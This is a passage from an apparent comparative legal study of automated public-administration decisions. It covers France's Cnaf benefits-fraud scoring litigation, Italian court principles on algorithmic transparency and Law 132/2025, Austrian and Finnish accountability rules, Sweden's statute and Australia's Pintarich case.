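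The Council's assumption about the committees is also somewhat doubtful. If a course with two hundred places receives five thousand applications, a committee may spend most of its time on the few hundred near the cut-off and accept the software's ranking for the rest. Each rejected applicant has formally had a human assessment, but whether it was meaningful under Article 22 depends on what the committee did with that applicant's file, and a general report on criteria will not show this.

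### Whether people get what the law promises

The Defender of Rights, France's national ombudsman, raised similar doubts in a November 2024 report on algorithms in public services. The Defender warned that human involvement in partly automated decisions can be missing or superficial, and that authorities often fail to meet their transparency duties. An ombudsman hears mainly from people with complaints, so the report cannot show how common these failures are. But people who never received a notice have little reason to complain about an algorithm, so their cases may never reach the Defender.

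The right to source code has had mixed results even for well-organised campaigners. The national family-benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), scores benefit recipients to decide whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is suing the fund over the score. Its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) recounts that Cnaf long refused to release the code it was using. On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the code of a new version, which had just come into use. Two weeks later the group asked for the previous version, in force when the lawsuit began, and had received no reply when it wrote its next brief. Although French law makes source code public in principle, the claimants had to argue for more than a year about a model whose variables they had not seen.

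### How the family-benefits score selects people

Cnaf calls the score a tool to support its checks. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the new version of the score as more transparent and points to the ethics committee and charter that now accompany it.

The fund calculates a risk score for each household every month. The published programs give every variable a coefficient, which translates into an odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it. If a household starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10 per cent, a characteristic with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The odds ratio of the next characteristic then multiplies the new odds. People can follow this arithmetic, and the coefficients stay fixed until the fund releases a new version. The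 ban on self-revising algorithms would therefore not block the score, even though it comes from a learning system.

The new version contains two models, because France has begun to fill in claimants' income declarations with data from other bodies. One model covers the months before this change and the other the months after it. The fund weights them by time and is due to stop using the first in March 2027, when the two years of data used for the score will all come from after the change.

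Claimants can correct the pre-filled figures, but doing so can count against them. The ethics committee's October minutes (Cnaf, 2025) record that households rarely report such differences and are mostly wrong when they do. A household that has corrected its income downwards by €150 in at least two quarterly declarations is 2.9 times as likely to fall into the "target" of the data mining. This may be statistically sound, but a claimant in Berg's position, who has a good reason to dispute the figure in the register, would attract suspicion by using the safeguard that should protect her from a wrong figure.

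The files with the highest scores go onto lists for the fund's inspectors. In 2021 these lists led to 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9 per cent of the 13.66 million households that received benefits that year. The inspectors do not see the scores, but the files appear in order of score. According to committee minutes quoted in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), inspectors check almost all the files in the top 1 per cent and far fewer of those lower down.

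### Is the score a decision?

Fifteen organisations brought the case, no. 498440, before the Conseil d'État in October 2024, and others have since joined them. The application, which the social workers' association ANAS has put online, challenges the fund's refusal to repeal its decision to introduce the score. The claimants knew of that decision only through documents and statements by the fund, whereas a Spanish authority would have had to publish a resolution before introducing the score.

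They argue, among other things, that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Relying on SCHUFA, they say that the score largely determines whether a check takes place, and that hiding it from inspectors changes nothing when the list is sorted by score.

According to its opponents, Cnaf argues that calculating a score is not a decision, that only an administrative act could be one, and that the score does not significantly affect anyone. The second argument is weak, because "decision" in the GDPR is a concept of EU law, and SCHUFA is not a public authority. In its November minutes (Cnaf, 2025), the fund's own ethics committee noted a real risk that a court will treat the process as automated despite human involvement if it finds the score decisive.

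The argument about effects is better, because a check, unlike the refused loan in SCHUFA, may leave the person no worse off. La Quadrature du Net answers that the fund designed the score to steer checks, and that if the score had no significant effect on them, it would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful under the GDPR. This is a good reply to the claim that the score does not influence checks, but it does not show that a check itself significantly affects the household. The Conseil d'État could decide the point either way.

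If the score is a fully automated decision, Article 47 applies, with its requirements for notice and appeal and its ban on using sensitive data. The fund would then have to work out whether it must notify everyone it scores or only those it selects. If the score is not a decision, a household may have no right to learn that an algorithm picked it out, because the CRPA also requires notice only for individual decisions. A later order to repay a benefit is an individual decision, but by then an inspector has examined the file, and the fund can say that the order rests on the inspector's findings.

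### The dispute over discrimination

The claimants' other main arguments do not depend on Article 22. They argue that the score discriminates indirectly, citing a study by Cnaf's own statisticians. The study compared the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores in 2024 to all recipients. Under both the old and the new version, people on minimum income support, housing benefit or the in-work benefit were over-represented in the top group, as were families who receive the allowance for disabled children.

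Cnaf disputes the study's reliability. The figures cover 5 per cent of households while checks reach only about 2 per cent, so strictly speaking the figures do not describe the people inspectors visit. The claimants think the pattern is extremely unlikely to disappear higher up the list, and they are probably right.

It is harder to say whether the pattern is justified. Cnaf acknowledges that its targeting falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones "by construction". It adds that the score selects fewer households with no income, and that choosing people at random or by the size of their benefits would only shift the burden. This is partly convincing, because benefits that depend on a fluctuating income produce more overpayments than fixed ones. But it explains less about the allowance for disabled children, which does not depend on income. The claimants also allege direct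 discrimination, on the ground that some variables relating to protected characteristics have odds ratios above 1. Cnaf says it needs this information to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using a characteristic to work out what a family is owed differs from using it to decide whom to suspect, and their view seems more persuasive.

A court that weighs justification will want to know how much the score achieves. Cnaf reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but the 2025 total comes from 29.2 million checks of all kinds. The claimants say that other ways of selecting cases work better, according to the fund's own statistics, and that the fund has to prove otherwise. A random sample, like the one German tax offices draw, would allow a fair comparison. The ethics committee expected the fund to find it hard to avoid a debate on random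 checks.

The new version has complicated the lawsuit, since the claimants challenged a refusal from September 2024 and the fund replaced the model in January 2026. The claimants now also ask the Conseil d'État to review the new model if it accepts the old one. They rely on the court's 2021 case law, which allows it to repeal a regulatory act that has become unlawful since its adoption. If the court lacked that power, an authority could escape review by updating its software before each hearing.

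La Quadrature du Net wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU, whose answer would apply to benefit offices across the EU. The association expected a hearing in spring 2026, and it is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled since.

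## Italy: court-made principles and the official who stays responsible

In Italy, judges developed most of the rules on automated decisions, whereas the French Parliament wrote its disclosure duties into statute. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, find no Italian statute that defines such a decision. The general law on administrative procedure, Law 241/1990, requires authorities to use IT tools but does not specify whether a program may decide. A 1993 decree provided for automated systems in public decisions, but a reform repealed that rule in 2016. By then, teachers were already suing over a program that had assigned them to schools.

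### A program assigns teachers to schools

Law 107/2015 authorised the education ministry to hire teachers permanently in several phases. Phase B filled vacant posts, and phase C filled additional ones a few weeks later. Applicants ranked all of Italy's provinces and said whether they preferred ordinary posts or posts supporting pupils with disabilities. On paper, the statute left no discretion, because it required the ministry to go through the provinces in the applicant's order of preference and, within each province, through the types of post.

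Upper secondary teachers who sued over posts in Puglia had received their offers in phase B. They had asked to stay in upper secondary schools, but the program gave them lower secondary posts, in subjects they had never taught and in distant provinces. In phase C, colleagues who ranked below them got the subjects and home provinces they wanted. The teachers complained that nobody had explained how the program worked, that the decisions contained no reasons, and that no official had assessed their individual situations.

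Some of this could have happened without a programming error. If posts near home became available only in phase C, a program that completed phase B first would send better-ranked teachers far from home and leave the nearby posts to lower-ranked ones. The teachers could not check this because they did not know how the program worked. The ministry's next program handled transfers between provinces in 2016. The ministry refused access to its algorithm that September, according to TAR Lazio's *Diritto di accesso all'algoritmo*, a ruling from the regional administrative court in Rome.

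The 2016 transfers led to more lawsuits, this time from teachers who were sent far away although there were free posts in the provinces they had chosen. The Rome court had dismissed the Puglia group's claim, but in 2018 it upheld one about the transfers. It held that computers may only assist an authority, and that in this case an unknown algorithm had entirely replaced the administrative work. In September 2019 it went further, ruling that an algorithm can never provide the procedural protections of Law 241/1990.

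### The algorithm as a legal rule

The Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, was much less hostile to the technology. In judgment no. 2270 of April 2019, which decided the Puglia group's appeal, it encouraged full automation of standardised procedures that involve reliable data and no discretion. It reasoned that a program is faster and rules out negligence or malice by the official handling the case.

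The court then held that the rule inside an algorithm is a general administrative rule with full legal force, even though its form is mathematical, because people write it and the machine only applies it. Like any other administrative rule, it must be transparent, reasonable and proportionate. It must also provide a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely.

The algorithm must therefore be "knowable", including who wrote it, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand, not just publish it. The courts must also be able to review everything, from how the program was built and what data was entered to whether the rule itself is reasonable.

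This reasoning would help Anna Berg, because she could challenge the instruction to count a single month's wages, including back pay, as an unlawful rule rather than a technical detail. Spain's Tribunal Supremo, by contrast, saw BOSCO as a program that merely applies the rules.

However, "full" review is no wider than a court's review of an official's decision. In a 2016 arts funding case described by Galetta and D'Ancona, the Council of State gave the ministry's complex formulas only limited review because the ministry had exercised technical discretion.

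The Puglia group won. The court found the procedure invalid on the ground alone that it was impossible to understand how the program had allocated the posts. It also found that the results seemed to contradict the statutory order of preferences. By then the teachers had already received most of what they wanted. In August 2017 the court had issued an interim order requiring the ministry to look again for suitable local posts, "beyond" what the software produced, and the ministry corrected the assignments in August 2018, about three years after the original offers.

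### Discretion, and a person who can overrule

The Council of State returned to the subject in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), which dismissed the ministry's appeal against the 2018 ruling on transfers but replaced the lower court's reasoning.

The ministry argued that the algorithm simply expressed its directives in mathematical form. The court answered that an authority must always prove such a claim and explain it in technical terms. The teachers in the Puglia case had shown specific breaches of the law, but this time the lack of transparency alone was enough. Italian law is stricter here than German law, since an authority that cannot explain its program may lose even if every assignment was correct.

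Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, treats this as a second phase of the case law, built on three principles. One of these, knowability, now includes a right to learn that an automated process exists and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Suppliers cannot claim confidentiality for their software, because by putting it at the service of public power they accept the transparency that comes with it. The CJEU was later more cautious about trade secrets. Galetta and D'Ancona believe that Italian authorities must also hand over the source code, though the judgment does not mention source code and puts more weight on a comprehensible explanation.

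The principle of non-discrimination requires authorities to correct data that would lead to discriminatory results. This principle was barely at issue in the case. The teachers' successful argument about unequal treatment concerned the ministry's restriction on teachers in disability support posts, not the program.

The third principle, "non-exclusivity", requires a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated decision. The court based it on Article 22 of the GDPR, without discussing the exception for decisions that national law authorises. The principle fits poorly with judgment 2270, which had treated the absence of human intervention as an advantage. The court also left unclear how much human involvement the principle requires, since it repeated its praise for procedures in which a computer leads directly to the final decision. It may be enough for an official to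 supervise a whole round and be able to correct individual results, but a stricter reading would require someone to look at each case.

The two judgments also differ on discretion. In April the court said that an authority may not delegate discretion to software and must exercise it beforehand, when it designs the program. In December it saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound decisions, and even doubted the distinction between bound and discretionary decisions, because every exercise of public power involves some assessment. German law, by contrast, excludes discretionary decisions from full automation unless a special statute allows it.

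The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an authority could settle in advance how it will normally use its discretion, and an official could correct the result where the general solution does not fit. The December remarks also have limited weight as precedent, because the transfers followed objective criteria and the court did not need to decide about discretion. The same section of the court nevertheless followed the December ruling in judgment 881/2020.

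In return for transparency, the court declined to apply every procedural rule in Law 241/1990 mechanically to algorithms. Its example was the duty to tell people that a procedure has begun. Berg could then get a good explanation of the refusal without having had a chance to mention the back pay beforehand.

Lawsuits over the transfers continued for years. La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), a legal journal, published a ruling in favour of a teacher who had challenged her transfer for the 2016–17 school year.

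### Records that the agency said it could not reach

A dispute over farmland in Sardinia shows how the principles work outside the school system. Two co-owners wanted to sue a man who claimed to be their tenant. To calculate their losses, they asked Argea, the regional agency that pays farm subsidies, what he had received since 2015.

Argea argued that it could not comply because algorithms in a central system handled the subsidies fully automatically, and the only way to extract the data was to pay the group of companies that ran the system. The Consiglio di Stato rejected this argument in judgment no. 4929 (2025). Argea was responsible for managing and paying the subsidies, so obtaining the data was its job, and it could not use the opacity of its own IT systems as an excuse.

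This removes an excuse that many authorities could otherwise use, since a supplier often runs the system. But the co-owners must pay any cost of reproducing the data, and the court did not say whether that includes the companies' fees. If it does, a high fee could make the right worthless for a small claim.

The ruling is also narrower than its language suggests. The co-owners wanted payment records, not an explanation of how the algorithms calculated the subsidies, and the automated decisions did not concern them. The court restated the principle of non-exclusivity, but it did not ask whether any official had been able to check the payments, because a dispute about access to files did not require it to.

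### Article 14: support only

The legislature began to adopt the judges' principles in 2023. Article 30 of the Public Contracts Code applies all three to public tenders and requires authorities to publish a list of the technologies they use. The article protects businesses that deal with the state but not benefit claimants, and some scholars want to extend it to other fields.

Law 132/2025 on artificial intelligence is more general, and has been in force since 10 October 2025, according to *Legge n. 132/2025* (2025), a notice from ANCE, the construction industry's association. Article 14 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) allows authorities to use AI to speed up procedures and improve services, if those affected can find out how it works and trace its use. AI may only support decisions, and its use must respect the decision-making power of the person, who "remains solely responsible" for the decisions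 and procedures in which the authority used AI.

The article does not expressly forbid full automation, and Parliament used firmer language elsewhere in the same law. It "always" leaves medical decisions to doctors, and it reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Article 3(5) adds that the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the EU's AI Act, which generally does not require a person to approve each decision. An authority could conclude that supervising the system as a whole is enough.

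Article 14 is better read as barring AI from deciding alone. A person who takes no part in a case has no decision-making power for the AI to respect. The word "support" also had an established meaning. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, quotes the Council of State's judgment no. 4857, which distinguishes algorithmic decisions from algorithms that merely support decisions "strictly" entrusted to people. Galetta and D'Ancona likewise read Article 14 as codifying non-exclusivity. As for Article 3(5), a limit on how the state may exercise its own powers is arguably not the kind of obligation the AI Act imposes, and reading Article 3(5) broadly would leave Article 14 with almost no effect.

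Even so, the article requires little of the official. The contrast with judges suggests that AI may establish the facts and interpret the law, leaving the official only to decide. If an official approved four hundred AI refusals with one click, the authority could claim to have complied with Article 14, though not with Article 22 of the GDPR. Italy's data protection authority has been more specific about tax, requiring qualified staff to carefully assess the overall position of a taxpayer selected by an algorithm before the tax office summons them.

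Article 14 also covers only AI systems as the AI Act defines them, so it probably doesn't cover Berg's program or, it seems, the program that assigned the teachers. The case law still applies to simple software, including the passage in judgment 2270 that encourages full automation. But full automation remains a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the general instruction in Law 241/1990 to use IT tools hardly counts as a law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

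### Can one official answer for the system?

Suppose a region buys a learning system, and an official in a small town must use it to decide housing allowances. The official did not choose the system, does not know why it recommends refusing Berg an allowance, and is solely responsible for the refusal.

This rule has some merit. Berg knows who has to justify the decision, and the official cannot blame the computer. An official who must answer for a refusal also has a good reason to reject a recommendation that makes no sense. Besides, officials have long signed decisions based on expert reports they could not have written themselves.

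But an official can call an expert and ask about back pay. A model may offer no comparable way to test its answer, and an official with a full caseload may have no time to try. An official who cannot understand or reject a result is responsible largely in name. Holding that official responsible could also protect the managers who bought the system and the people who specified it, who had more influence over the outcome. This matters in Italy because the state relies heavily on outside suppliers. Its main programme for buying innovative technology, Smarter Italy, has a budget of more than €90 million.

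Article 14 requires authorities to train their staff with the resources they already have. Deputati PD, the opposition Democratic Party's group in the lower house, objected that the bill provided no extra money, and pointed out that almost a third of municipalities in Campania, Sicily and Calabria are insolvent or close to it. The party had an interest in criticising the government, but the text of the law confirms the lack of extra funding.

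"Solely" probably means that the machine cannot be held responsible, while the authority still can. The Council of State had insisted in judgment 8472 that the decision be attributed to the body that holds the power. Article 28 of the constitution also extends civil liability for officials' unlawful acts to the state, and an ordinary statute cannot change that. Berg could therefore still sue the authority. The clause's effect on the official's own liability is less clear. An official who followed an approved system without any warning sign may not have been at fault, and would then face no consequences despite being "solely responsible".

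Galetta and D'Ancona read the Public Contracts Code as requiring an internal algorithm manager, a named person who can explain the system to bidders. They reason that an official who can explain a result can also sensibly confirm or reject it. In the housing office, such a manager would give the official someone to ask. Article 14 identifies only the person at the end of the process. It does not require an algorithm manager and, unlike Spanish law, does not make authorities name the body that specified the system.

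*Schema di decreto legislativo*, the Italian government's draft decree to implement parts of Law 132/2025, covers the powers of the supervisory authorities and AI in training. It gives general supervision of AI systems to the national cybersecurity agency and a narrower role to the data protection authority. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the decree. Since the draft focuses on supervision, the courts will probably have to decide how much an official must understand before signing.

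## Austria and Finland: constitutions that require an answerable authority

Italy's Law 132 makes one official solely responsible for a decision but does little to ensure that this official can control the system used to make it. The Austrian and Finnish constitutions also require someone to answer for what the state does, and lawyers in both countries have derived limits on automation from that requirement. Austrian courts ask whether the responsible authority really controls the program. In Finland the main question has been whether an injured person could still hold individual officials to account, if necessary in a criminal court.

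### Austria: the chain of instructions

Under Article 20 of Austria's Federal Constitutional Law, administrative bodies work under the direction of the highest organs of the federation and the states. Unless the constitution provides otherwise, they must follow their superiors' instructions and account to them for what they do. A minister can therefore tell an office how to treat back pay, and parliament can question the minister about the result. This chain of command relies on a person at the end who can receive an instruction and act on it, but an instruction has no effect on a program until somebody changes the code.

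Ferrari Zumbini explains that § 18 of the General Administrative Procedure Act (Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, AVG) requires an authorised person to approve each written decision by signing it. The decision must also state that person's name, which makes the last link in this chain visible. Anna Berg's refusal would have to name the official who approved it, but no official did.

The Austrian Constitutional Court permits automated decisions if a specific statute attributes them to the competent authority and makes the signature unnecessary. *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States* (Jančát, 2025) traces this position to the 1980s and, citing a 1987 judgment, explains that the authority the law holds responsible must actually be able to exercise decisive influence on the computer-supported process.

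A statute that attributes decisions to an authority does not thereby give the authority influence over them. Suppose a statute declares that the housing office has approved every refusal issued by a national computing centre, although the office can neither see the program's rules nor have them changed. The office would then answer for something it does not control, and under the 1987 reasoning the statute should fail. It is less clear how much influence is enough, for example when an office can correct individual results but not the rule behind them.

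Without a special statute, the administrative courts reject purely automated decisions but accept those that a machine produced and an authorised person approved for sending. An official who approved four hundred refusals with a single click would probably satisfy this test, because it requires only that someone with authority release them. The refusals would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

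### The tax rule, and what it leaves out

Austria has a general statutory basis for automated tax decisions. § 96(2) of the Federal Tax Code (Bundesabgabenordnung, BAO) treats them as approved by the competent authority without anyone having to sign them. This is a legal fiction, and some Australian statutes contain similar clauses. The Austrian provision fills the gap that § 18 AVG would otherwise leave and gives the taxpayer an authority to proceed against, but it does not require anyone to test the software or record who checked its rules.

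According to Jančát, Austrian tax offices use automation for decisions on late payments and annual income tax adjustments. Other authorities award study grants automatically under a separate statute when the application contains all the necessary facts. Since 2015, Austria has also paid family allowance without an application when its registers hold the necessary data.

People affected by these decisions must rely mostly on the ordinary guarantees of administrative law, which can be strict. In 1985 the Supreme Administrative Court held that a system's limited ability to produce reasons does not excuse poor ones. The German legislature had accepted much the same excuse in 1976. The Austrian legal scholar Franz Merli, on whose work Jančát relies, concludes that authorities may not use "black box" AI in their decisions.

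That conclusion is convincing for refusals but weaker for grants, because an authority may omit its reasons when it gives applicants everything they asked for. A model that nobody understands could then approve some claims and pass the rest to an official. The Constitutional Court has not settled the matter, since its rulings concerned deterministic programs, and Ferrari Zumbini describes the debate over AI as still open.

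Austria has an elegant solution for traffic fines based on camera evidence. The authority can impose the fine without a hearing, but the driver can object within a set period without giving any reason. The objection cancels the fine, so the driver owes nothing for the time being, and an ordinary procedure follows. This would not work as well for Berg, because a tenant still has no allowance after the refusal is cancelled.

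Merli would like rules, at least in some areas, on checking the quality of algorithms before authorities use them. Finland adopted such rules for its whole administration after a dispute about who could go to court and against whom.

### Finland: a director-general as the answer to everything

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts. Members of a board answer for decisions they supported, and an official who presents a case for decision answers for the outcome unless they record a dissent. Anyone whose rights are violated or who suffers a loss through an unlawful act may demand that the official be punished, and may claim damages from the public body or the official as the law provides. If a program refuses Berg's claim, it is hard to say which official act she should complain about.

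Finland has no constitutional court. A committee of members of parliament, the Constitutional Law Committee (perustuslakivaliokunta), examines bills before parliament adopts them. Its most important opinion on automation, Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), concerned an immigration bill. The government wanted the Finnish Immigration Service to decide cases by computer alone where the law required no hearing, mainly cases in which the applicant would get what they asked for. An earlier version had lapsed before an election, after the committee criticised it for, among other things, neglecting § 118 of the constitution. The new bill therefore made the service's director-general responsible for the automated procedure and every decision it produced.

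The committee called this arrangement illusory and artificial. The bill gave the impression that only the director-general could be liable, which contradicts § 118, and it did not specify what the director-general would be liable for. Finnish criminal law must define offences precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable, and a director-general who has never seen a file has done nothing in that case that a court could examine. Probably nobody would have been convicted of anything, even though the bill made the director-general responsible for everything.

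This criticism also exposes a weakness in Austria's tax rule. The rule treats a decision as approved, which settles whose decision it is. But if the decision is unlawful, an investigator cannot use the fictitious approval to find out who made a mistake.

The committee also considered automation unsuitable for decisions that require broad discretion, and it found that the bill did not say clearly enough which cases could be automated. It wanted the government either to limit automation to granting requests that affect nobody else, or to define the remaining cases precisely. It said the GDPR was not a sufficient basis, because that regulation was written to protect personal data and does not guarantee good administration. It told the government to stop proposing separate rules for each field and to examine the need for a general law.

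### From immigration to tax

The tax administration was already automating on a much larger scale, and it had no such law either. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy of Finland's parliamentary ombudsman, found its automated procedure unlawful because it had no precise statutory basis that took account of good administration, legal protection and officials' liability. She recalls relying on the committee's assessment in a later statement on a tax bill (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausunto*, 2022). In one of the cases behind her decision, the system had charged a man tax he had already paid and added a 20 per cent surcharge. The administration removed the charge only after he asked for a correction.

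Automation continued while the government prepared the general law. A second opinion, Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 81/2022 vp* (2022), quotes the government's figures. The tax administration issued at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year, about 5 million of them on personal income tax. Kela, the national benefits agency, issued about 70,000 a year ending housing allowances.

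The finance ministry estimated that without automation in the matters covered by its draft tax bill, the administration would permanently need 872 more person-years of work each year. Sakslin replied that efficiency and savings on staff do not justify departing from the constitution. She also noted that officials could handle rejected requests for more time to file or pay, along with certain similar requests, in only about two person-years. Even when the total for the whole system is large, then, an authority may easily be able to leave some kinds of decision to people.

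### Which cases the 2023 reform lets a program decide

The general law has been in force since 1 May 2023. Its two main parts are a new chapter 8 b in the Administrative Procedure Act, published in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), and a new chapter 6 a in the act on information management in public administration. Chapter 8 b determines which cases an authority may automate, and chapter 6 a sets out what the authority must do before and after it starts.

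§ 53 e covers decisions that no natural person "checks and approves". This wording handles the four hundred refusals better than the Austrian and Spanish rules do. The official who clicks once has approved the refusals but not checked them, so they probably count as automated.

An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case judgement, or if an official or other case handler has already assessed the parts that do. In Berg's case, an official could decide whether her back pay is regular income and enter the answer, and the program could then calculate and issue the decision. In German law this would tend to count as partial automation, because an official has dealt with the part that requires judgement. Under the Finnish act it is still an automated decision, with all the duties that follow, because nobody checks the final result.

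The Finnish test also differs from the German one in that its criterion is judgement instead of discretion, so a vague term can rule out automation even in a bound decision. The committee added that the principle of proportionality may require an assessment of the particular situation even where the text of the law is clear. If authorities followed this reasoning, they could hardly automate any refusal without first checking for unusual circumstances.

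Parliament corrected this test before adopting it. Under the government's bill, a case passed if the authority had concluded beforehand that such cases needed no individual judgement. The committee objected that the lawfulness of automation would then depend on the authority's opinion rather than on the case itself. The adopted text drops that wording, so Berg can argue in court that her back pay did require judgement, whatever the office believed when it commissioned the program.

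### Why learning systems are excluded

The reform's definitions appear to rule out machine learning as the basis of an automated decision, although no provision mentions it. § 53 e requires the decision to rest on processing rules drawn up on the basis of the applicable law and prior consideration. The information management act defines these as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance. The wording appears in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* (2022), the parliamentary record of the adopted text. Nobody draws up the weights of a trained model in this sense, so freezing the model does not help in Finland, although it can be enough to avoid France's ban on self-revising algorithms.

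The more realistic way around this limit is to use other kinds of software before the final decision, which is the only stage the chapter regulates. An authority may use such software to investigate a case or to choose which files an official should see. The committee noticed this gap and suggested that parliament consider general rules for those stages too. An analyst could also find a pattern in old files and write it down as a rule, for example that the office refuses applicants whose income has changed more than three times in a year. A person would then have drawn up the rule, but it would still need a basis in the applicable law, and the housing statute provides none.

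### Responsibility before the first decision

The second part of the reform settles the question the director-general clause had left open. It bases responsibility on the work people do before the program makes any decisions and while it is running.

The authority must first record how it has divided these tasks among its staff. It must then document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documents must show how the procedure avoids discrimination, investigates the facts and hears the person, and how it gives reasons or why it may omit them. Somebody must check that the content is lawful and approve it, and the documents must record who did so and when, so that if the rule on back pay is wrong, the official who approved it can be identified.

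Before starting the system, and whenever it changes it, the authority must make sure that the system works as documented. It must name who is responsible for this quality assurance and who is responsible for the work afterwards, which includes monitoring the decisions and dealing with errors. If the authority discovers an error that could affect outcomes, it must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction. So if Berg's complaint reveals a mistake in the rule, the office has to correct the procedure as well as the refusal she received.

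The authority may not begin automating decisions until it has made a formal deployment decision. The deployment decision must state its legal grounds, list the documents it is based on, identify who made it and give a contact for questions. If a change requires the conditions to be reassessed, the authority must make a new deployment decision. It publishes the current one on its website, along with how and why it automates. Spain also names those in charge before a system runs, but it names bodies, whereas Finland requires named individuals for the tasks most likely to go wrong.

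For at least five years after a case, the authority must be able to show which rules decided it and at which stages a person took part. It must keep the documentation and the deployment decision for at least five years after the year it stops using the system. An investigator can therefore trace Berg's refusal to the rule behind it and to the person who approved that rule. Under § 28 g, the criminal rules on officials' liability, except those on removal from office, apply to that person even if they are an ordinary employee of the public body and not a civil servant.

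None of this guarantees that somebody will be liable, partly because dividing the work among several people can leave each of them with too small a share of the mistake to be held liable. But a prosecutor would at least have actual conduct to examine. The committee had found the government's version of the second part so unclear that officials might not know what they were liable for, and it said the bill could pass by ordinary procedure only if that part was clarified. It also objected to the bill's description of an "operating process" that "produced" decisions. Parliament replaced this with a "decision procedure", a modest change that makes it clearer that the chapter concerns the exercise of public power.

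### Review by a person, and the exception for tax

Berg can also have a person review her refusal. Under § 53 f, an authority may automate a decision addressed to a natural person only if that person can request a full review free of charge, normally from the same authority. § 53 e forbids the authority to decide the review request automatically. The authority need not offer a review when the program grants a request that concerns nobody else. Companies also receive automated decisions, but a limited company cannot rely on the review condition. According to *Automated decision-making*, an undated page from Finland's business information service YTJ, the patent and registration office processes some notifications and applications without an officer verifying and approving the result.

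The decision must state that a program made it and where to find the deployment decision. Unlike other Finnish decisions, it does not have to name an official who can provide further information. The omission is odd in a reform so concerned with identifiable people, and a general contact address only partly makes up for it. The committee added that telling people afterwards is not enough. The GDPR requires authorities to inform them when collecting the data, for instance when an applicant starts filling in the form.

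Finland's data protection ombudsman doubted whether a later review satisfies the GDPR, because the program has already processed the data before the person can ask for a human. The SCHUFA judgment does not require a hearing before the decision, which makes this doubt less serious.

Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 88/2022 vp* (2022) deals with a government bill to relax the ban on automated reviews for tax and customs. The bill would let a program decide a review request if it accepted the taxpayer's claim. Taxpayers don't need protection from a decision in their favor, but the bill's explanatory notes also described a secret risk assessment that would look for unusually high or low figures. Under the notes, taxpayers would be expected to submit their claims in a structured form that a computer could read.

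The committee thought such a risk assessment would replace the judgement that § 53 e requires, or at least severely restrict it. It also feared that taxpayers would simplify their arguments to fit the form. Someone in Berg's position might leave out the explanation about back pay because the form had no field for it, and so lose the main benefit of a review. The committee left room for some uses of risk assessment, such as weeding out obvious errors, but wanted the law to define the conditions. It had no such objection where the taxpayer would receive a new decision and could request a review of it.

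Authorities that had automated before the reform received 18 months to adapt. Since November 2024 they have needed a deployment decision to keep using their older systems, so 2025 was the first full year in which the new rules applied to both old and new systems.

### Sweden: one clause in a list

Sweden regulates the same question briefly. § 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several jointly, or automatically. The clause does not exclude discretion or learning systems, or require a deployment decision.

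This spares Swedish authorities a lot of paperwork, and they must still investigate each case and give reasons as usual. A careful authority may well document and test its program as thoroughly as a Finnish one. If it does not, a Swedish tenant in Berg's position has no published deployment decision to consult to find out who introduced the program and on what grounds. § 28 also contains none of the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires in a law authorising automated decisions. Sweden has to rely for these on its general rules on correcting and appealing decisions, and those rules would have to give Berg a right to have a person reconsider her case.

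## Australia: the Pintarich ruling and Robodebt

Sweden's clause at least establishes that an automated decision counts as a decision. Australia has no such general rule. Some federal statutes treat a program's output as an official's decision, but many don't mention automated decisions. A court therefore had to determine whether a computer-generated letter that no official had read was a decision.

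### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerns Joseph Pintarich, who had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office told him that he owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to use its discretion to waive all the interest.

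Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, handled the request, and he and Pintarich agreed by telephone on a lump sum payment by the end of January. According to Celantano's note, the office wanted the tax paid "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. But Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to show his bank.

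Celantano typed data into a template for bulk letters. The program produced a letter, which went out on 8 December under a deputy commissioner's name without Celantano having read it. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office then demanded a further $344,604.90 in interest and later told him that it had sent the letter in error. In 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in the letter and could not reverse that decision.

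### Must somebody have made up their mind?

All three judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter offered to settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest. They said such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive more than $75,000.

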